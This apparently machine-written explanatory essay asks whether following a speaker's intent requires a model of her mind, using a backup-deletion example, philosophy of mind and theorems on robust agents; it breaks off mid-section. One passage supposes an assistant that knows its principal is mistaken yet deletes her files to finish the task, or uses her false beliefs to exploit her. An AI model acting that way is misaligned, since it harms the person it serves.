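# Does following a speaker's intent require a model of the speaker's mind, or only reliable behavior?

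## What it means to follow a speaker's intent

People usually leave what seems obvious out of their requests, and they are sometimes wrong about the facts. *Intent following* means doing what a person meant by a request, even when the words are incomplete or rest on a mistake. It is a central aim of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, but people have long disagreed about what it requires. Some hold that only reliable behavior counts, while others argue that an assistant without a working model of the person it serves will go wrong in unfamiliar situations.

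Suppose a woman who looks after an office server tells her AI assistant to "delete the old backup." She believes that the new backup has finished, but the copying stopped overnight before it was done, so the old backup is the only complete copy of her files.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to delete her old backup because she thinks the new one is complete, but the new one stopped before it finished. An assistant that follows her words literally deletes the old backup. An assistant trained to ask before every deletion asks, "Delete the old backup?" The question may save the files if it prompts her to check the new backup, but she may simply say yes because she still thinks it is complete. An assistant that keeps track of what she believes notices that the new backup stopped, infers that she probably wouldn't have made the request had she known, and tells her before deleting anything.

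Asking by habit and tracking her belief often lead to the same result, but they can lead to different results when the details change. If she says "write tonight's backup over the old one", she hasn't mentioned a deletion, so the habit is never triggered and the files are lost. Or perhaps she read the failure notice this morning and still wants the old backup gone, because it holds a customer's records that she has promised to erase. Her words and the state of the disk are the same as before, but the right action changes because she believes and wants different things.

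The woman is the assistant's *principal*, the person or organization an AI system acts for. Developers already hold their systems to a similar standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes among its risks a case similar to the backup case, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, tells the model to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who wants "a word that means happy" may like several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content. The document separates a principal's immediate desires from her final goals, and adds background preferences she might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.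 It also says the model should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, so asking is part of following intent. The habit in the backup case falls short because it produces the same question whether or not anything is unclear.

### What a speaker means

In an influential account, the philosopher Paul Grice (1957, *Meaning*) argued that a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience "by means of the recognition of this intention". He compared a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving. Only the wave depends on the driver's seeing what the policeman wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at you at night. She intends you to believe that your own lights are off and to recognize that intention, and she intends your recognition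 to be part of your reason for the belief. For commands, Grice later took the intended effect to be that the hearer forms an intention to do the thing, partly because the speaker wants it done.

If Grice's account is right, what a principal meant is a fact about her mind, but it doesn't follow that an assistant needs a model of that mind. Grice was explaining what meaning consists in, which leaves open how a hearer arrives at it, and he said he did not want to fill ordinary talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". One standing objection to his account, also set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people seem to understand most sentences immediately, without reasoning about anyone's intentions.

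Grice's account is also narrower than intent following. He counted only the speaker's primary intention as part of what she means, not the further effects she hopes for. By that standard, the principal did mean that the assistant should delete the old backup, and the assistant that obeyed her words understood her correctly. But it missed her reason for asking, which was to remove a spare copy while keeping a good one. Intent following includes that aim, so it is closer to what Anthropic calls final goals.

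### Beliefs, desires and the Sally-Anne task

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason with them. Psychologists test for it with *false-belief tasks*, which ask what someone will do when their belief about the world is mistaken. In the classic Sally-Anne task, as Leslie (2000) describes it, Sally puts a marble in a basket, covers it and leaves. While she is gone, Ann moves the marble to a box. The child being tested then has to predict where Sally will look when she returns. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know the marble has moved. Leslie explains that a correct prediction has to take account of both Sally's desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. Like Sally, the principal with the failed backup did not see what happened, and her request makes sense only in light of what she believes.

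A *mental-state model* is an internal representation of what someone believes and wants. A system can use it to predict that person's actions and to infer her aims from what she does. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, describe the classical picture, in which an observer has a theory of how mental states drive actions and inverts it to infer the most likely mental states from the actions. They note that this is only one proposal about how people infer mental states. Others hold that people simulate the other person's decision in their own minds, or read mental states fairly directly from visible features.

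Passing the Sally-Anne task does not establish that a machine does so the same way people do. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which a child or an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and counts as recognizing itself if it reaches for its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would show nothing about self-recognition. Someone who says that a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, "has" theory of mind may mean that its answers match people's, that it reaches them by the same computation, or that this computation specifically uses a theory of minds to work backward from behavior to mental states. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and test scores bear directly only on the first.

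In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) use *literal theory of mind* for success at predicting others' behavior or mental states, and *functional theory of mind* for success at adapting one's own actions to a particular partner. They score prediction by its errors and adaptation by *regret*, which is how much worse a policy (a rule for choosing actions) does than the best possible policy in the same situation. In the backup case, an assistant shows literal theory of mind if it answers correctly when someone asks whether the principal thinks the new backup has finished. It shows functional theory of mind if it holds off and tells her. Good prediction does not guarantee good adaptation. In simple repeated games, Riemer and colleagues found language models that predicted a partner's moves well but still chose their own moves badly.

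Literal and functional theory of mind are both measures of performance, and neither implies a model of mental states, although the word "literal" suggests that the first is an actual theory inside the machine and the second an imitation. Riemer and colleagues state that a system could predict a partner perfectly without any description of the partner's mental state, for instance by relying on a variable perfectly correlated with the ones the partner is considering. They add that adapting well does not necessarily require an explicit model either.

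### The two views at their strongest

According to the behavioral view, a principal needs an assistant that dependably does the right thing in all the situations where she will use it. A model of her mind adds nothing if the assistant already does this, and doesn't make up for its mistakes if it doesn't. Riemer and colleagues defend a version of this view for theory of mind in general. They argue that anyone describing a capability should "focus on the problem it solves" and keep the method of solution separate. In their view, the definition should include an explicit model only if systems with one could produce behavior that systems without one could not. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, algorithms with and without an explicit model can express the same behavior.

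That last argument is only about which policies can exist, not which of them a given course of training will find. The opposing view starts from that second question.

Requests come from beliefs and desires, which can combine in endless ways. A system that represents what a person believes separately from what she wants, and has learned how the two produce a request, can work out the right response to a new combination, just as someone who knows how to multiply can multiply two numbers she has never seen together. A system that relies on habits can only respond based on how the new case resembles old ones. Resemblance is a poor guide under *distribution shift*, a change between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it encounters later. Hu and colleagues apply similar reasoning to testing. Because researchers can't test every behavior that theory of mind makes possible,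 Hu and colleagues would rather they look for the underlying computation than catalog behaviors. Put this way, the view is a prediction about where systems will fail and makes no claim about consciousness or inner experience.

Whether following a speaker's intent requires a model of the speaker's mind depends heavily on what counts as a real model. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on language models that can act, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish a weak and a strong sense of *world model*, a system's internal representation of its surroundings. In the weak sense, a network has a world model if researchers can decode the state of the world from its internal activity. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, play a causal part in what the network does, and support generalization to new situations. Applying the strong sense unchanged to minds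 risks making it true by definition that following intent requires a model, since a system that lacks whatever supports generalization will fail to generalize. To make the claim refutable by evidence, its defenders have to identify a model of the speaker's mind by its structure: separate representations of what the speaker believes, what she wants and what is actually the case, all of which affect the output. It is then an open question whether systems with that structure do better in new situations than systems without it.

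### Shortcuts

Testing an assistant on many requests doesn't by itself settle whether it follows a speaker's intent, because the assistant may have learned shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as rules that score well on the usual tests but fail under harder conditions, such as those often found in the real world. A shortcut gives right answers on familiar cases by using a feature that only happens to accompany the right answer. In the paper's example from vision, a network appears to classify cows perfectly well but fails when shown a cow on a beach, because most cows in its training pictures stood on grass and it learned to rely on the grass.

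An ordinary test would not have revealed this. Developers usually split their data at random, train on one part and test on the rest, so the cows in the test pictures also stand on grass. A network that detects grass will give almost the same answers as one that detects cows, and earn almost the same score. Geirhos and colleagues state that it is impossible to tell such rules apart as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Telling them apart requires pictures that differ systematically from the training set, with cows and grass shown separately. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that collecting more data of the same kind is not enough, because very large datasets have systematic biases too.

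A language model could also pass a false-belief task without tracking what anyone believes. Hu and colleagues imagine a story in which Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually in kitchens.

An assistant in the backup case might have a better rule than asking every time: never delete a backup unless a newer, complete one exists. This rule refers only to what is on the disks, not to anyone's beliefs. It would save the files in the original example and give the right result for nearly every ordinary request, because people almost always want to keep one good copy. It gives the wrong result when the principal has read the failure notice and needs the customer's records erased. If a developer's test requests included no one like her, the developer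 could not distinguish this rule from belief tracking.

A rule that doesn't model mental states isn't necessarily a shortcut. By definition, a system that relied on the perfectly correlated variable Riemer and colleagues have in mind would never fail because of it. The dispute is largely about whether such a variable exists for human intentions, outside games with only a few moves, and whether training would find it.

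### Three questions in one

Arguments about whether an AI system "really" grasps what people mean tend to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether a system understands its principal and whether its success will carry over to new cases are separate questions. The first depends on what goes on inside the system and on what the word "understand" requires, so two people could agree on every experimental result and still answer it differently. The evidence for the second comes from changing the conditions and observing what the system does, and a definition of understanding doesn't help answer it. A system could do well on such tests, and act as its principal intended, for reasons that a philosopher would refuse to call understanding.

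A language model may infer what another party believes and still not act on it. Van Duijn and colleagues give three possible explanations for this gap between literal and functional theory of mind. The capacity may be missing, the model may have it but not use it spontaneously, or the model may represent the other party's belief without that representation affecting its choice of action. The remedies would presumably differ. A better prompt might elicit an unused capacity, but it won't supply a missing one. Van Duijn and colleagues see some support for the second explanation in the success of prompts that have a model reason about its partner first.

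An assistant might accurately represent that its principal is wrong about the new backup and still delete the old one, because training rewarded it for finishing tasks. So even if following intent requires a model of the speaker's mind, having such a model does not guarantee that a system follows anyone's intent. A system can also use its knowledge of a person's false beliefs to exploit her, which is one reason Riemer and colleagues give for measuring how well models adapt to the people they interact with.

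## Philosophical arguments about whether the inner process matters

In the original backup case, the woman's files are safe whether her assistant tracks what she believes or follows a rule about disks that happens to give the same result. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about systems that behave alike but work differently inside. Some hold that behavior settles whether a system thinks or believes anything, while others hold that two systems could behave identically in every situation even if only one of them had thoughts or beliefs.

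### Belief as a pattern in behavior

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. In the *physical stance*, you start from its material makeup and the laws of physics. In the *design stance*, you assume it works as designed, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing how it works inside. In the *intentional stance*, you treat it as a rational agent. You decide what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

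An assistant could use the same strategy to follow someone's intent. Dennett's working rule is to attribute to an agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. By this rule, the woman who read the failure notice knows that the new backup is incomplete. The woman who hasn't seen the notice believes the backup is complete, and she bases this false belief on true ones, perhaps that the copying started last night and normally finishes by morning.

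Dennett also used the intentional stance to explain what belief is. If the stance reliably predicts much of a system's behavior, the system has beliefs, and that is "all there is to being a true believer". People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. A lectern doesn't qualify as a believer, because predicting that it will stay put because it wants to be where it is adds nothing to what we already knew about lecterns. On Dennett's account, if the best way to predict an assistant's behavior across many situations is to suppose it believes that its principal is mistaken, then it does believe that. Finding no stored sentence to that effect inside the assistant would not refute this.

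But Dennett also thought that rich enough behavior tells us something about what is inside. A simple thermostat has a state that we might call a belief that the room is too cold. The same mechanism would regulate the water level in a tank if it were connected to a different sensor, so the state has little to do with heat in particular. Suppose the device also gets a camera that can recognize shivering people, a microphone for complaints, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition requires more internal structure and makes the device harder to move to any other job. Dennett argued that eventually we can say the device represents its surroundings, and that an inner state is a representation because of the role it plays in regulating behavior.

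He also gave a reason to expect such representations to be compact. A small increase in what a system has to handle can multiply the internal complexity it needs, yet the brain is finite and keeps learning new things. Dennett inferred that the brain must represent the world in some economical and extendable way. He thought it probably uses some kind of language-like code, mostly because nobody could imagine an alternative in any detail. But he warned against treating this as inevitable. He had no doubt that beliefs and desires describe a real pattern in people's behavior, but he thought the claim that a matching pattern exists inside their heads needs separate evidence.

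Daniel Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle competing with an ordinary person to predict what will happen after a phone call. A woman answers the phone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating every physical interaction along the route, including how the driver brakes to avoid a collision. An assistant could therefore predict its principal's behavior in principle without attributing beliefs, but it would need far more information than any assistant will have. By attributing beliefs and desires, the person can make the prediction from a brief phone call, and it would still hold if most details of the traffic changed.

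Riemer and colleagues reach their behavioral conclusion without any theory of belief. They argue that researchers should define theory of mind by the problem it solves, and that once a system can predict others well, it makes no practical difference whether it contains an explicit model of them. This is a sensible rule for definitions, but it assumes that someone can tell when a system has solved the problem. A developer sees how an assistant handles the requests in the test set and has to guess how it will handle others. The method the assistant used is evidence about those other requests, even if it has no place in the definition.

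### Block's machine

The best-known argument that behavior is not enough is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block defends what he calls psychologism, the doctrine that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all. He argues against a view inspired by the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to this view, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.

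Block's machine has that capacity for a conversation of up to an hour. A typist can produce only a finite number of different strings of sentences in that time. A large team of programmers picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker makes sense. To keep the replies in character, they might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. They store the list in the machine, which only has to search it. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

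Block imagines a machine whose programmers wrote all its replies in advance. It responds sensibly to anything a judge might say, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first. He compares the machine to a man who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

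Block claimed only that at least one kind of process, searching a huge store of ready-made answers, can't produce intelligent behavior. He thought intelligence requires a certain richness of processing, but admitted he couldn't say much about what that richness is. He did not conclude that a thinking machine has to work the way people do. He imagined Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our movies, but process information quite differently, and he said that denying their intelligence would be "crude human chauvinism".

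An assistant built on Block's plan would store the right response to every sequence of requests, notices and disk states that could occur in the woman's office over the next year. It would warn her in the original case and erase the customer's records when she wanted them erased. Nothing in it would represent what she believes, but it would respond correctly all year, so she would have no practical reason to prefer a system that understood her. Block's machine therefore counts against both sides of the dispute about intent, because it suggests that perfect behavior neither amounts to understanding nor logically requires a model of the speaker's mind.

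The programmers in Block's story must have had a model of her to fill in the table, but they could be long gone by the time she makes a request. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that the table could be made without programmers. If a computational model of a human mind is possible, an automatic procedure could convert it into a table by working out its replies in advance. McDermott concludes that we can't simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent, since it may be an optimized, shorter-lived version of an intelligent program. In the office, a table made this way would give the same responses as the model it came from until the year ended, and none after that.

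### The size of the table

Block estimated that his list would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, if there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber calculated the longest conversation that a physically possible list could cover. He put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10<sup>200</sup> bits. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length, so a list that size covers only about 670 bits of conversation. English carries roughly one bit per character, so this is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech.

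In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber lowered the limit to about 27 seconds by accounting for the time a signal needs to cross the machine's storage. A machine with a one-mile radius and a more realistic storage density of one terabit per cubic centimeter would last less than six seconds.

Block replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If "intelligence" meant the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent system with that capacity would be inconceivable, but he had described one. A defender of the behavioral view could add to the definition that the system must avoid an exponential explosion. Block counted this change as a concession to psychologism, because it puts a condition on the inner process. Shieber accepts Block's logic but argues that observers can establish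 the extra condition from behavior alone, because nothing that fits inside the universe could pass a long enough test by memorizing the answers.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) also focuses on resources. Even if two people exchanged 10<sup>20</sup> bits, a table of all their possible conversations would be finite, so no one can say that a lookup table must fail in principle. The objection has to be that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures intelligence as the logarithm of the number of cases a system handles, divided by the storage it uses. A table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10<sup>400</sup> entries and scores almost zero.

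These replies separate two claims about intent following. The first is that no conceivable system could follow a person's intent without modeling her mind, and Block's machine is a good reason to reject it. The second is that no system anyone could build and train would follow her intent reliably without such a model. Block's machine is not a counterexample to this second claim, because it could not be built.

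A table must be very large even to cover one office. Suppose ten facts bear on the woman's requests, and she may be right, wrong or unaware about each. Suppose also that there are ten things she may or may not want. That gives 3<sup>10</sup> × 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 million, combinations of beliefs and desires, and the table needs an entry for each. A system that represents the beliefs and desires separately needs only twenty settings and a procedure for combining them. A table also has no answer for cases it doesn't list. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that goes up to 12 times 12 doesn't include 13 times 12.

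However, a system can be compact without modeling minds. The rule against deleting the last complete backup, for example, is extremely compact. Any assistant that people use has to compress somehow, but the argument from size doesn't establish whether it does so by representing beliefs or by using rules about disks, phrases and typical users.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can seem like "a thought experiment come to life". But language models are far too small to be Block's machine, although *Representation in large language models* notes that they can store particular inputs with their outputs, many of them overlapping in the same parts of the network. A more realistic worry is the mixture Block mentioned when he considered how to make his machine smaller, which would combine a modest number of stored conversations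 with a "bag of tricks" like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot. That program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question. A system combining the two would fit on a computer and do well in ordinary conversation, but unlike Block's original machine, it couldn't handle some conversations.

### Matching answers and matching computations

Hu and colleagues frame the dispute in terms that researchers can use when testing language models. They treat reading someone's mind as a mapping from her observed actions, *A*, to the mental states behind them, *M*. A model achieves *behavior-matching* if it infers the same mental states from those actions as a person would (*M′* = *M*). It achieves *computation-matching* if the function it uses to infer them, *f′*, is the function people use, *f*. Hu and colleagues note that a model that looks up memorized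 products gives the same answers as someone who works them out, but this is no evidence that it has learned to multiply as people do. They add that people sometimes use lookup tables too.

In this notation, the weakest of their three claims about "having" theory of mind requires only that *M′* equals *M*. The second adds that *f′* equals *f*, and the third adds that this shared function inverts a causal theory of minds. The list omits a case that matters for alignment, in which a system inverts a causal theory of minds differently from the way people do. Such a system would not match the human computation, but it might still have everything its principal needs.

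Hu and colleagues' mirror-test robot, which reaches for its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, shows how much knowing the process can help. When the robot passes the test, its engineer concludes that either it recognizes itself or the test doesn't work for people either, but neither conclusion follows. Anyone who has read the robot's one rule can predict how it will fail. If a child with a red dot on her forehead stands in front of it in place of the mirror, the robot will reach for its own forehead. No such experiment would expose Block's machine during its one-hour test, because its programmers have stored a sensible response to everything the judge could try.

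According to Hu and colleagues, this distinction explains much of the disagreement over whether language models have theory of mind. Researchers who say they do have mostly shown that models give the same answers as people on standard tasks, while those who say they don't have mostly altered the tasks to find out whether models reach their answers in a humanlike way. Altered tasks still test behavior, but well-chosen ones can rule out some processes without a look inside the model.

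### What "genuine" could require

The claim that an assistant needs a "genuine" model of its principal could mean several things, which matter to the principal in different ways.

They might mean that the assistant predicts the speaker accurately. This matters because an assistant that is wrong about what she believes will warn her when she doesn't need it and stay silent when she does. But accurate prediction is only literal theory of mind, which doesn't imply that the assistant has a model of her mind or that it acts well.

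They might mean that the assistant works out her mental states by the same computation a person would use. It is hard to see why she should want this for its own sake. People often misread each other, and an assistant that didn't share their mistakes would serve her better. Block's Martians, who process information differently from us, would make good assistants. But human likeness does matter as evidence. If an assistant computed as people do, we could use our experience of where people succeed and fail to help predict where it would. Without that likeness, a test designed for people can mislead. Riemer and colleagues point out that when people can predict what someone will do, we assume they will use the prediction in deciding what to do themselves, but we can't assume this of a language model.

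A more demanding meaning is that the assistant has a single causal model of how beliefs and desires produce actions, and uses it both to predict actions and to infer the beliefs and desires behind them. The assistant would predict that the woman will ask for the old backup to be deleted if she believes the new one is complete and wants to keep one good copy. It would infer that belief and that wish from her request and the unread notice. If she then mentions that she has read the notice, a single correction changes both what the assistant expects her to do and how it interprets what she has already said. An assistant that predicts and infers by separate habits might update only one. This difference is directly relevant to handling new combinations of beliefs and desires, and the causal model need not resemble human thought.

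Finally, they might mean that the representation drives what the assistant does. Researchers can test this with a *causal intervention*, which changes one variable to see what depends on it. If they alter the part of the network that seems to encode her belief and the assistant's action stays the same, the assistant probably doesn't use that part. That would matter to anyone hoping to oversee an assistant by reading its internal states.

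Block's argument addresses a different question, whether the system itself thinks. He imagined a robot that behaves exactly as you would because it contains a theory of your psychology and a description of your current mental state, from which it deduces what you will do. He doubted that the robot would be thinking, although Shieber reports that Block later thought this claim went too far. Whether or not it thinks, the robot would contain an excellent model of your mind, and an assistant that used such a model to serve you would meet every requirement here except human likeness.

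### From a different process to failure on new cases

A language model won't necessarily fail on new cases just because it works differently from us, though critics often infer that it will. Two different processes can give the same answers everywhere. A pocket calculator and a child doing long multiplication work differently, and the calculator doesn't get worse when the numbers are unfamiliar. Block described another machine, which simulates a person by computing the path of every particle in her body. In his view it is arguably not intelligent, but it doesn't depend on a list of answers that could run out. It could probably run for a decade on the same apparatus it needs for an hour, because it solves the same equations over and over.

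The inference holds when the process relies on something that doesn't always lead to the right answer, and the new cases include ones where it fails. This happens to the robot when the mirror is gone, and to the rule about backups when the woman wants her last complete copy erased. If the process still leads to the right answer in the new cases, the difference in process does no harm. For example, an assistant that only sorts incoming invoices for one office may do very well with simple rules as long as the invoices keep coming in the same form.

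Riemer and colleagues describe a kind of variable that is perfectly correlated with what the other person is thinking. For example, an assistant might check whether the woman has opened the failure notice. If she hasn't, it warns her before deleting anything, and if she has, it does as she asks. This rule refers only to a file and gives the right result in both versions of the case. But it gives the wrong result if a colleague told her about the failure by phone, or if she opened the notice and misread it.

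A developer could add phone calls to the rule, then conversations, then signs that she misunderstood. If all these cues updated one internal variable that could differ from the actual state of the disk, and that variable affected how the assistant handled every later request about backups, it would function as a representation of her belief, whatever the developer called it. Dennett's thermostat changed in much the same way as it took on more functions. Researchers who study chimpanzees have long argued about how to distinguish representing another's mind from following rules about behavior, since an animal that seems to know what another can see may only be doing the latter.

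A model of minds can also fail on new cases. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Fabio Cuzzolin (2026) argues that only theory of mind has the potential to cope with rare situations, because people's mental lives are much richer than their observed behavior. But he calls it an open question how it could do this, since a system must learn its theories of people from observation too, unless someone builds them in. An assistant that has learned from thousands of office workers that people read their notices may represent beliefs separately from desires and still be wrong about a woman who never reads hers. The advantage of modeling her mind is that she can correct a specific mistake, and the correction will carry over to her other requests.

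Behavioral tests can support claims about cases that no one has tried, if testers sample at random from the whole space of possible cases. Shieber compares this to throwing darts randomly at a board that is partly red. If enough of them land on red, most of the board is probably red. In his example, a system has a general capacity if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and it passes the test if it does so in three-quarters of a random sample. With 100 conversations, a system without the capacity has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of passing, and with 1,000 the chance is around 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. If the tester keeps to topics that she knows the system handles well, the result is what Shieber calls a "cooked demo", and an observer can't infer from it how the system would handle other topics.

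Developers of assistants rarely meet that condition, because they can't sample next year's requests. They also need far more than a general capacity. An assistant that makes a disastrous mistake on one request in 10,000 has about a 90 percent chance of handling 1,000 randomly chosen requests without making it. If its developers knew that it relies on the notice and not on what the woman believes, they would know to try a request that follows a phone call.

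## Mathematical results on whether robust behavior requires a model

A developer who doesn't know how an assistant works inside can judge it only by its scores, and simple arithmetic shows how much the developer can miss that way.

Suppose every request in the training data comes from a woman who says "delete the old backup" and believes that the new backup is complete. She is right in 98 percent of the requests. In the other 2 percent, the copying has failed and the assistant should warn her. An assistant that simply obeys her words does the right thing 98 percent of the time. If the office then gets a less reliable disk and her belief is true in only 60 percent of requests, the same assistant does the right thing only 60 percent of the time, because obeying her is right only when her belief is true.

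The table compares this assistant with three others. One checks the disk and never deletes the last complete backup. Another warns her if the new backup has failed and she hasn't opened the failure notice. The last one tracks what she believes and, for now, is never wrong about it.

| When she asks for the deletion | Right action | Obeys her words | Checks the disk | Checks the notice | Tracks her belief |
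|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New backup complete, as she thinks | Delete | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| New backup failed, notice unopened, she thinks it is complete | Warn | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| New backup failed, she has read the notice and wants the data erased | Delete | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| New backup failed, notice unopened, but a colleague phoned her and she wants the data erased | Delete | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
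| New backup failed, she opened the notice but misread it | Warn | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |

The training data contain only the top two rows, so every assistant except the obedient one scores 100 percent. A less reliable disk doesn't separate those assistants either, because it makes failures more common but adds no new kind of request. A developer would need requests like the third row to see the disk rule fail, and requests like the last two to see the notice rule fail. If the five rows made up 40, 30, 15, 5 and 10 percent of next year's requests, obedience would score 60 percent, the disk rule 80, the notice rule 85 and belief tracking 100.

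A real belief tracker would make mistakes. If it failed on 5 percent of each kind of request, it would still beat all three rules next year. But its 95 percent accuracy on the training data would be the lowest of the four, and a developer who chose by that score would reject it.

Each rule in the table fails under some change in conditions. Several recent theorems address the general question of whether an agent that copes with enough changes, or enough different goals, must have learned how its environment works.

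### Agents that cope with changed conditions

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes an agent's environment as a *causal Bayesian network*. This is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given the values of its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision, and then receives a utility, a number that depends on the decision and the state of the environment.

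They represent changes in conditions as causal interventions. A *local intervention* alters a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables, such as setting it to one value or swapping yes and no. A *mixture* picks one of several local interventions at random, with given probabilities. The agent knows which change has occurred but can't practice under the new conditions. Knowing the change only makes the task easier, so an agent that must detect the change itself also has to learn everything this setting requires.

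Richens and Everitt's theorems apply under two main assumptions. First, the agent's decision must not affect the environmental variables that determine its utility. A doctor who sorts patients by risk satisfies this assumption, but a robot that moves things around does not. Second, the best policy must depend on the conditions, since otherwise a single fixed policy would always be enough. The theorems also take the utility function as known.

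Theorem 1 states that if an agent acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions, an observer can use its policies alone to work out the whole causal network over the variables that influence the utility, including those the agent never sees. This holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions depend on finely tuned parameter values, as when a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average.

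Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption that the agent is optimal. If the agent's regret is at most *δ* under every such change, the observer can recover an approximate network. For small *δ*, the errors in the network's probabilities grow in proportion to *δ*. Some weak causal links may also be missing. Theorem 3 is the converse. The network is enough to calculate an optimal policy for any of these changes, and small errors in the network lead to proportionally small regret.

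The proof works by locating the point where the agent switches from one decision to another. Richens and Everitt don't discuss assistants and their principals, but the backup case shows how the method works. Suppose the new backup has failed. If the woman is mistaken about this, warning her is worth 9 points more than deleting. If she already knows, warning her is worth 1 point less, because it wastes her time. An observer who knows these values wants to find *p*, the probability that she is mistaken when the notice is unopened. In that case, the average advantage of warning is 9*p* − (1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 1.

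The observer now describes a lottery to the assistant. With probability *q*, the notice stays unopened. With probability 1 − *q*, someone makes sure she knows about the failure, so deleting is better by 1 point. An optimal assistant deletes when *q* is 0 and, if *p* is more than a tenth, warns when *q* is 1. It switches from deleting to warning where the expected gains from each are equal, at *q*(10*p* − 1) = 1 − *q*. If the observer sees the switch at *q* = 1/8, then 10*p* − 1 must equal 7, so *p* is 0.8. The observer can therefore work out *p* from the assistant's decisions, even though the assistant never stated it.

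The observer repeats the procedure with the notice opened. If the switch now comes at *q* = 1/2, *p* is 0.2. Opening the notice lowered the chance of a mistake from 80 to 20 percent, so the notice must affect what she believes. Richens and Everitt recover the whole network this way, changing one variable at a time while holding the others fixed. They also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and recovered the causal structure from the agents' decisions.

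### The principal's mind as part of the environment

The theorems allow for hidden variables, which could include a principal's belief and desire. In the office example, the state of the disk affects the notice, and both the notice and conversations with colleagues affect what the woman believes. Her belief and desire together produce the request. The assistant sees the disk, the notice and the request, but not her belief or desire.

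If its regret stays low under every mixture of local interventions on these six variables, an observer could recover from its policy how her beliefs arise and how they combine with her desires to produce requests. A rule about disks and notices alone would not keep regret that low. Richens and Everitt do not apply their result to this case, and the application depends on some conditions that their own examples meet more easily.

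One assumption is that the assistant's decision does not affect the relevant variables. But a warning is meant to change what the speaker believes. The assumption can still hold for a single request, because the relevant belief is the one she held when she asked, and a later warning can't alter that. It fails in a long conversation, where each reply changes the beliefs behind the next request.

The application also assumes that beliefs and desires help cause what people say, an assumption that on Dennett's view needs separate evidence. If some other process produces requests, a robust assistant's policy would contain information about that process instead.

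Finally, the theorems describe what a robust agent has learned, not how to train one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal network that its training data don't determine. For instance, a learner that knows exactly how often two variables occur together can't, in general, tell which one causes the other. The office's training data have the same gap. In every request after a failed copy, the notice is unopened and the woman is mistaken, so no learner could tell from these data alone whether to respond to the notice or to her belief.

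### Agents with many goals

An agent may also face many different goals while its environment stays the same. In Richens, Abel and colleagues' *General agents contain world models* (2025), the environment is a finite set of states, and each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state eventually, then that one immediately afterward", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth*, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest sequence. An agent with *failure rate* *δ* has a chance of achieving any goal up to that depth that is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance.

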